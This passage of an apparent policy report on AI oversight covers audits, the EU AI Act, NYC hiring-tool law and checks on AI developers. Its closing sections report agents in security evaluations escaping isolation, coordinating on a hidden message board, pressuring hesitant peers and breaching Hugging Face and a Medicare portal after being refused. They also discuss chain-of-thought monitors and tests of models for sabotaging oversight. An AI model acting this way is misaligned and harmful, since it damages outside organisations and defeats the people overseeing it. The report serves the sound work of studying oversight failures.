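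The crumple zone concerns who gets blamed after something goes wrong, whereas the nominal responsibility described earlier concerns who is answerable on paper beforehand. The claims handler could easily take the blame. If a newspaper reports the burst-pipe refusal, the insurer can truthfully say that a person made the final decision, without mentioning that she had 25 files that day or that a manager chose the system and the target.

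The Alabama lawyers are a poor example, because any of them could have looked up the cases. Senior people are sometimes blamed too. In September 2024 Australia's Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of Human Services, had breached its code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt (Wong, 2024, *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*). One secretary's breaches included an inadequate response to whistleblowers and a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme (The New Daily, 2024). These findings came almost five years after the government had stopped relying on averaging, too late to prevent any of the false debts.

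An organisation can make a crumple zone less likely by recording, for each important decision, who chose the system, who set the workload and who could have stopped it. Managers may dislike this because the record would lead an investigator to them.

### Existence and effect

Surveys show that the three lines model is common. Schuett cites one of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who had heard of the model reported that their organisation followed it. In another, of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% had adopted it. Both surveys rely on answers from internal auditors, who are part of the model, and measure whether organisations have it, not whether it finds errors in AI or anything else.

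As of 2022, Schuett had found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk. The evidence on internal audit alone was somewhat better. In a survey of 37 German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had not been audited, but passing an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the risk. Other studies linked internal audit to stronger controls and to preventing and detecting fraud. Those fraud findings may not apply to errors such as a misreading of corrosion, which leave no missing money to trace.

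He suggests that the evidence is thin partly because nobody can run randomised trials on how organisations are structured. That is true of whole companies, but a single company can still measure how quickly its own hierarchy responds to objections. It could record when somebody first objected to a fault, when the objection reached a person able to fix it, and when that person fixed it. In the Robodebt case, the objection reached two ministers within months, but the fix took about five years.

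## Regulators and outside auditors

An insurance regulator will probably never open the burst-pipe file, because it supervises many insurers and this one alone handles 10,000 household claims a month. So the regulator has to get people inside the company to check the claims, and then find out whether they did.

### Reaching a decision from outside

Regulators have several tools for this. The table applies them to the insurer's corrosion fault.

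| Tool | How it could expose the fault | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to assign a competent checker | She compares the system's reason with the invoice | She has no time to open the invoice |
| Records | An inspector can count the refusals that mention corrosion | The insurer deletes them, or nobody counts |
| Outside audit | The auditor runs settled claims through the system | The audit tests something else |
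| Incident report | The regulator learns of the fault and warns other insurers | The insurer doesn't recognise it as an incident |
| Inspection | The inspector picks files by cause of damage | She comes once in five years |
| Complaint | Several similar letters suggest a pattern | Customers believe the refusal letter |
| Penalty | Managers have a reason to look for faults | The fault saves more than the penalty costs |

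The tools depend on each other. An inspector can use a complaint to decide where to look, but she can find other affected customers only if the insurer kept its records.

A penalty's deterrent effect also depends on the chance of being caught. In the earlier example, 180 wrong corrosion refusals got past the handlers in a month. If each was worth €4,200, the insurer saved €756,000. A one-in-ten chance of a €5 million fine has an expected cost of €500,000, less than the fault saves in a month. Few managers would deliberately keep the fault for this reason, but one who never investigates the savings also leaves it in place.

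### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's human oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools for recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance, but not tools for settling household claims. A customer claiming for a burst pipe therefore has to rely on ordinary insurance law, which EIOPA's 2025 opinion explains to supervisors. An AI tool that the same insurer used to rank job applicants would normally be high-risk.

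Article 14 is mainly addressed to the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Leaving aside the two-person rule for biometric identification, it works like this:

1. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.
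3. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider either builds them in or specifies what the deployer should do.
4. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

Article 26 covers the deployer, here the insurer. The insurer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system on them, cooperate with the authorities, and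 keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Suppose the hiring tool marks down anyone with a gap in their employment, and an applicant who spent two years caring for her father ranks 212th out of 300. Article 14 should ensure that a recruiter can see why and change the ranking, and Article 26 should ensure that the recruiter has the training and authority to do so. But neither article specifies what share of wrong rankings the recruiter must catch. A recruiter who reads only the top 30 applications will never see this applicant's, and if a regulator finds the pattern eight months later, the logs may already be gone.

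Breaking these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for recruitment tools and other listed uses, but an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force six days earlier and delayed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

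The European Commission's powers over *general-purpose models* took effect in August 2026. These are models, such as large language models, that other companies can build into many products. The Commission can demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model, require changes and impose fines. It could therefore penalise the developer of the language model inside the hiring tool for poor documentation, but it couldn't use these powers to penalise the insurer for a recruiter who never opened the applications. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk duties. Until those duties start, the rejected applicant has to rely on other laws, such as data protection and discrimination law.

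### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, with each day of use counted separately. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

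The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its *impact ratio*. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it would allow an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

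The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group, while rejecting good and bad applicants alike. Employers need a different test to find out how often their tool is wrong.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the results, using all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. About three quarters of the published reports used data from real applicants, and 16% used test data. Some of the test data had little to do with hiring, and at least one audit used scores from a random-number generator.

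In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, and some describe very small groups, so this doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. In the city's own example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. If *x* applicants are missing, and all of them belong to a group with *a* known applicants of whom *s* were selected, that group's true selection rate lies between

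*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

The city's example has 250 people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anything from 27% to 66%. Their impact ratio compared with white applicants could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27, which makes the published 0.84 look much less reassuring. Across the audits that disclosed how many people had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption, compared with 28% if those people resembled the known ones.

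### An unknown number of violations

Most employers appear to have published no audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents, which a job seeker should be able to find, and spent up to half an hour on each site. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

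The researchers explain that nobody can know whether the other 253 were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have used one and decided that the law didn't cover it, which the city's rules make fairly easy. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

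Suppose two employers buy the same tool. The first gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, and experience and an interview 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the same three at 30%, 35% and 35%, so it doesn't. An applicant sees neither set of weights, and the second employer doesn't have to tell anyone how it reached its decision.

The compliance rate therefore can't be calculated, because the number of employers the law covered is unknown. If it covered all 267, 5% had published a required audit. If it covered only the 14 that published one, the rate was 100%. The number of employers that failed to publish a required audit could be anything from 0 to 253. Even these limits are uncertain, because some employers may have published audits the law didn't require, and the students may have missed some audits.

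Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 used this discretion, replying that the law didn't apply to them. As one lawyer told Law360, an employer can opt out by deciding that the law doesn't cover it. But Law360 also said the study found that most employers had opted out of complying, which is more than the evidence shows.

The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Only nine of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8, but some auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A client might withhold a bad ratio because publishing it could help someone sue, whereas withholding it risks a modest fine. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

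A better law could require every large employer to file a short statement listing its hiring tools and explaining why each is or isn't covered. This would add some paperwork for employers, but an inspector could check whether the statement was true. The AI Act partly does this by requiring a provider to document its reasons if it decides that a tool on the high-risk list isn't high-risk, for example because the tool performs only a narrow preparatory task. Providers can't use this exception for tools that profile people, as most tools for ranking applicants presumably do.

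### Checking the enforcer

New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he found the enforcement "ineffective". The department had identified one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, whereas the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems.

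The 17 potential violations are unproven, and a single company may account for several. Still, the gap is large for two reviews of the same documents. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so better procedures might have narrowed it. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the department's review could not have found employers that failed to publish a required one.

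The department mostly waited for complaints and received few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology supplier's blog post, reports two in two years. The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to see what happened to complaints, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, though that percentage apparently comes from only 12 calls and the true rate is uncertain. Rejected applicants also seldom know that a tool ranked them, let alone that its audit is out of date, so the low number of complaints is clearly poor evidence that employers were complying.

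*Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to investigate without a complaint. But Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller found the department could act on its own initiative, though it rarely did. The law's wording supports the Comptroller, since it lets the city's lawyers bring a case and doesn't mention complaints.

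The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. Its lack of evidence therefore does little to show that non-compliance is not widespread. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that conducts these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

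New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has been tougher in other areas. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* describes a January 2026 settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay. Couriers can at least see what they earned, so underpayment is much easier to discover.

### Green's objection

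New York's law relies on audits and published results, while many other rules rely on a person to review the system's output. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that relying on human review can make matters worse. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies.

1. These policies let a government use a flawed or risky algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it.
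2. People are generally unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect.
3. If the oversight doesn't work, the condition doesn't protect anyone from the algorithm's flaws.
4. The condition nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe, and lets agencies and suppliers shift blame to the person overseeing it.
5. Therefore, these policies legitimise flawed algorithms without correcting them.

Premise 1 fits some laws better than others. The AI Act also requires providers to manage risks, test their systems and meet accuracy standards, so human oversight isn't the only protection it offers. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, though oversight can partly work. Premise 4 is plausible, but whether it holds depends on the audience. The Ombudsman's report on Robodebt reassured ministers but not the welfare groups that kept objecting.

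Most of the disagreement is about premise 2. Skitka's students followed more than half of their aid's wrong instructions, which supports Green. The radiologists in the Swedish trial often overruled the AI system, which suggests that trained people with time and good images can resist its advice. So the premise is too strong for people in general, but it may well be true of a claims handler with 25 files a day.

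The usual reply is that organisations can design oversight better and test whether it works, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* takes this approach. It judges oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and it offers a template for documenting who does what. It also divides the work into layers. At the insurer, a handler who corrects a single refusal would be in the real-time layer, a risk team that gets the system retrained would be in the systemic layer, and an officer who enforces legal duties would be in the compliance layer. This division helps because the handler doesn't have to find a pattern that only shows up in monthly totals. But it is a framework, and the insurer would still have to measure whether its own version catches errors.

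Green could accept nearly all of this, since he doesn't want governments to remove the human and keep the algorithm. He wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the form of oversight it plans to use, and to submit that case for public review. He and the defenders of oversight therefore differ mainly over what should happen when nobody has tested the oversight. Under Green's proposal the agency couldn't use the algorithm, whereas most of the policies he criticises let it go ahead once it has named an overseer.

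Green's argument is stronger where a wrong decision can ruin someone. The insurer could run a simple test by planting known errors among its claims and agreeing beforehand how many misses would be too many. The handlers in the earlier example, who missed 73% of errors, would exceed any sensible limit. Article 14 could support such a test, since it requires "effective" oversight, but a regulator would have to insist on the test.

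### Setting limits before an agent acts

Reviewing each decision becomes harder still when an AI agent takes dozens of small steps an hour. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a researcher's correspondence. Approving every reply saves her little time over writing them herself, but if she only reads a monthly summary, she may learn too late that the agent has been disclosing unpublished work.

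Baum and colleagues propose that the human overseer do most of her oversight before the agent starts. She sets out rules, values and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her, and later inspects its logs and revises the rules. They argue that this is compatible with Article 14, and that she remains answerable for what the agent does even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This means she can't blame the agent if she left out a rule it needed.

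At the insurer, a rule might require an agent to pass a claim to a handler whenever an invoice contains both "burst" and "corrosion". This would save the customer her €4,200, but only if somebody had thought of corrosion in advance. Baum and colleagues recognise that the person may specify the wrong rules, the system may translate them badly or disobey them, or the inspection may miss what happened. The inspection also relies partly on the agent's own justifications, which may be as misleading as the one-line reason in the refusal letter. Setting limits first seems necessary for fast agents, but someone still needs to read a few invoices.

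### Who chooses, pays and punishes

Three American schemes from 2026 rely on outside auditors to check AI companies or their systems. They differ most in what happens if a company ignores the auditor.

Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require outside safety audits of the most advanced AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with earlier laws in California and New York, which rely on developers' own disclosures. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains that developers must also publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General within 72 hours.

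California has focused on auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analyses an earlier version, which set minimum standards for audits that other state laws require but did not appear to require any company to have one. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March 2026 version that banned conflicts of interest and provided for reports of auditors' misconduct.

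The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, September 2026), but it isn't legally enforceable.

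| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million | Depends on other laws | The six signatories, by their own promise |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | Probably the company, from the registry | Probably each company |
| Who pays | The developer, presumably | Probably the company | Probably each company |
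| Who can punish | The Attorney General can seek penalties from developers | The state can police auditors | Nobody, under the accord itself |

The Illinois audits begin in January 2028. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the harm would come mainly from the publicity. Publicity is the accord's only sanction, although a company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises might face action under ordinary consumer-protection law.

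None of the schemes clearly takes the choice of auditor away from the company, a weakness they share with New York City's rules. Those rules exclude auditors who helped build the tool, work for the employer or the supplier, or have a financial interest in either. But an auditor who meets every condition still hopes the client will hire her again next year.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. *Null Compliance* cites a 2013 study of industrial plants in Gujarat, India, by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. Normally each plant chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several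 things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the change in payment alone.

An AI system is harder to measure than chimney smoke, and an auditor assigned at random may spend her first month learning how it works. A state could make this happen less often by assigning auditors from a registry like California's for three years at a time. It could pay them from a levy on developers and have a second auditor repeat some of the tests. Companies would object, with some reason, to giving a stranger access to their secrets, but banks already have to show their records to examiners they didn't choose.

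## Who checks the AI developers

Unlike banks, the companies that build the most capable AI models still mostly choose who inspects them. Laws requiring outside audits are only starting to appear, so the people who check OpenAI, Anthropic or Google usually work for the company, compete with it or are invited by it.

| Who checks | What they can see | Power to delay a release | Who publishes the result |
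|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Logs and unreleased models, at least on their own projects | Only by persuading someone in charge | The company, if anyone |
| Safety committee or board | What executives and test teams report | Yes, if the company's rules grant it | The company |
| Rival developer | Models already on sale, sometimes with fewer safeguards | None | The rival |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to share | None | The evaluator, often after the developer's redactions |
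| Government | Depends on the law or on an agreement | In some places | The government |

The last row varies most. The European Commission can now require changes to a general-purpose model, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to share. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that it sometimes carried out simulated attacks nobody had asked for. The institute reported this on 28 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. Customers didn't know the results until then, though OpenAI may well have.

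### Colleagues and boards

A developer's staff are closest to its work, and Anthropic has made some of its own staff official critics. In 2025 it assessed the *sabotage risk* from its models, meaning the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the assessment, and Anthropic published the review alongside it. The assessors did not endorse every concern the review raised. They thought more discussion could have settled some disagreements, but preferred to publish without waiting for consensus.

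That is a better peer check than most firms manage, because outsiders can read what the colleagues disagreed about. But the reviewers share an employer with the people they review, and a team that objects can't stop a release unless somebody senior agrees. An employee who loses the argument can resign and speak publicly, but she then loses access to the evidence.

Boards have authority that colleagues lack. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This is formally the strongest internal check in the table, but the committee relies on briefings from the company's leaders, so it has the same problem as the insurer's board with its quarterly summary.

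### When rivals test each other

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Both companies published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*).

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulations, with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off. It looked for flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing, willingness to help people do harm, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. PYMNTS's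 *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some "concerning behavior", especially around misuse.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models often avoided inventing facts by declining to answer, which they did in up to 70% of cases on some tests. In the terms used earlier, this reduced misses but increased false alarms. Both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were better at resisting prompts meant to make them break their safety rules than general chat models like GPT-4.1 (VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*).

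Anthropic's praise for o3 is fairly credible because it went against the company's commercial interest. The criticism is harder to interpret because both companies knew they were about to publish reports on each other's models, which gave each a reason to be polite. A rival's tests are still useful, because a company may have trained its model, deliberately or not, to do well on its own tests.

Neither company could make the other change anything. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results came out, and said the new model flattered users less and invented fewer facts. Customers could compare the models and the companies could fix what they chose, but no finding could have delayed a launch because every model in the exercise was already on sale. An exercise limited to public models would also have missed the worst incidents of 2026, which involved models that had not yet been released.

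### Reviews of risk reports

METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage (METR, 2025). The report argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR read unredacted drafts and agreed with the overall assessment.

METR (2026) repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 and published its review on 12 March. Anthropic shared its full report and a draft of the stress-testing team's review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every place where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence.

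METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions. It considered how much the company had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether anything important was missing as a result. Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a passage was cut to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment, so this may be the most useful thing an outside reviewer does.

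METR's second review of 2026 was more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems automating AI research, which could speed up the development of dangerous models. Anthropic planned changes to the report while METR was working on the review, so METR published two versions of the review on 8 May. Two objections remained in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

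The first was about survey evidence. METR's own research had shown how hard it is for people to report accurately how much AI helps them. In an experiment it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Newer tools may help much more, but that doesn't make people better at judging how much they help.

The second was that Anthropic's argument didn't account for what might happen before AI systems could do all of the research. Suppose people still have to choose the experiments but AI does everything else, and the work goes three times as fast. A company could truthfully report that it hadn't automated its research, yet have only a third as much time to notice a dangerous result.

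METR had seen enough to make these substantive criticisms. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, and the May review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model. A review that arrives three months after release is too late to protect anyone from the model it examines, though it can improve the next report.

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, so it avoids the problem that New York's hiring auditors have. It does accept access to the companies' models and free use of them, and a company that disliked a review could withhold both next time. Apart from that access, METR's influence comes from its reputation, so its reviews are a horizontal check.

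### How OpenAI missed its own warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Many of the agents escaped, coordinated through an improvised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had anticipated parts of this. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

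| 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident were still unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
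| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service | They took it offline, closed the known gaps and let evaluations restart on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI started stopping the evaluations |
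| 20 July | Credentials found by OpenAI matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public a day later |

Like the claims handlers who spot the corrosion pattern over lunch, the team in May was close enough to see the problem, but its observation didn't reach the people who could act on it. If the incident response leaders didn't know about the message board, the directors on the safety committee probably didn't either.

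Poor communication doesn't explain the decision on 27 June, however. The responders had found the message board and connected it to the evaluation, and they could have recommended stopping, but they judged that it wasn't necessary. This may have looked reasonable at the time, because they had no example of agents breaking into another company. A more senior person with the same information might have made the same decision.

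On 5 July, OpenAI treated a systematic fault as a one-off. It repaired the service that the agents had taken over, which cleared the message board as a side effect. But the agents still tended to look for ways around their limits, and on 8 July they found new workarounds and rebuilt the board. The insurer would make the same mistake if it paid the burst-pipe customer without changing the system's settings.

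Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days, with the help of AI models that sorted its security alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that it had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on its own systems. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to realise that it was Hugging Face's attacker, though Hugging Face's investigators already had the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

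OpenAI has since changed who can stop a test and when. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June. It is probably the most valuable change because it doesn't depend on anyone guessing correctly how serious a strange event is.

The company also requires automatic monitoring of the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes while it works, in more of its training and tests. These monitors were not running during the July evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. They may do less well on an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from this incident.

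### Agents as each other's peers

The agents could read what the others were doing, so they could potentially have checked one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. A few refused to take part.

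OpenAI describes a case in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, with no authority over it, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and carried on. A human colleague might also give way to a confident peer, but about 95% of the participants here were copies of one model, so their judgements were hardly independent.

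### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and spoke to nine researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

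The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of them added by OpenAI. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The period covered was 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data from 7 July onwards. So the investigators could not examine why nobody acted on the warnings of May and June, and the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of its worst failure of oversight. That account is quite unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more credible, but it leaves out who decided what and why.

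OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, guaranteed by law if necessary. This seems right for serious incidents. Wijk and colleagues could do useful work on restrictive terms because OpenAI chose to cooperate, and another company might not.

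According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already said that in a full investigation, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, investigators could interview staff and read transcripts that had some gaps. They couldn't run the model mainly responsible, and how its training had produced the behaviour was out of scope.

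Three people had only six days to review 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was examining. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

### Embedded evaluators

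In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged to do the same, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. As of early October, neither company appears to have announced that any embedded evaluators have started work.

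An evaluator based at OpenAI in May might have heard about the message board from the team that saw it. She would need to be free to talk to staff without a manager present, and to take what she heard to the board or a regulator. If she could only report to the managers running the tests, she would be one more person who knew about the problem and couldn't stop it. She might also grow sympathetic to the people she worked with every day, much as the Dutch board members came to trust the managers they oversaw. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce that risk, although the companies would worry about their secrets.

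### The other breaches

The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to search its older records, where it found another breach. On 18 June, during an internal test, an agent researching public spending on medicine had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

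The portal's operators did not notice the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the system had repeatedly refused the agent, which then found a way around the refusals (bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report). The refusals could have served as a warning if anyone had been monitoring them. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

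Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there opened the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That may explain a delay of a few days, but hardly four weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) notes that OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

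On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also broken out of tests, breaching three real organisations during badly configured evaluations that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach nine days earlier, which may have prompted Anthropic to look through its own records, though the dates alone can't establish that.

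The evidence on Google is the thinnest. bzh.life mentions only briefly that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, which is doubtful if any of Anthropic's breaches happened in April.

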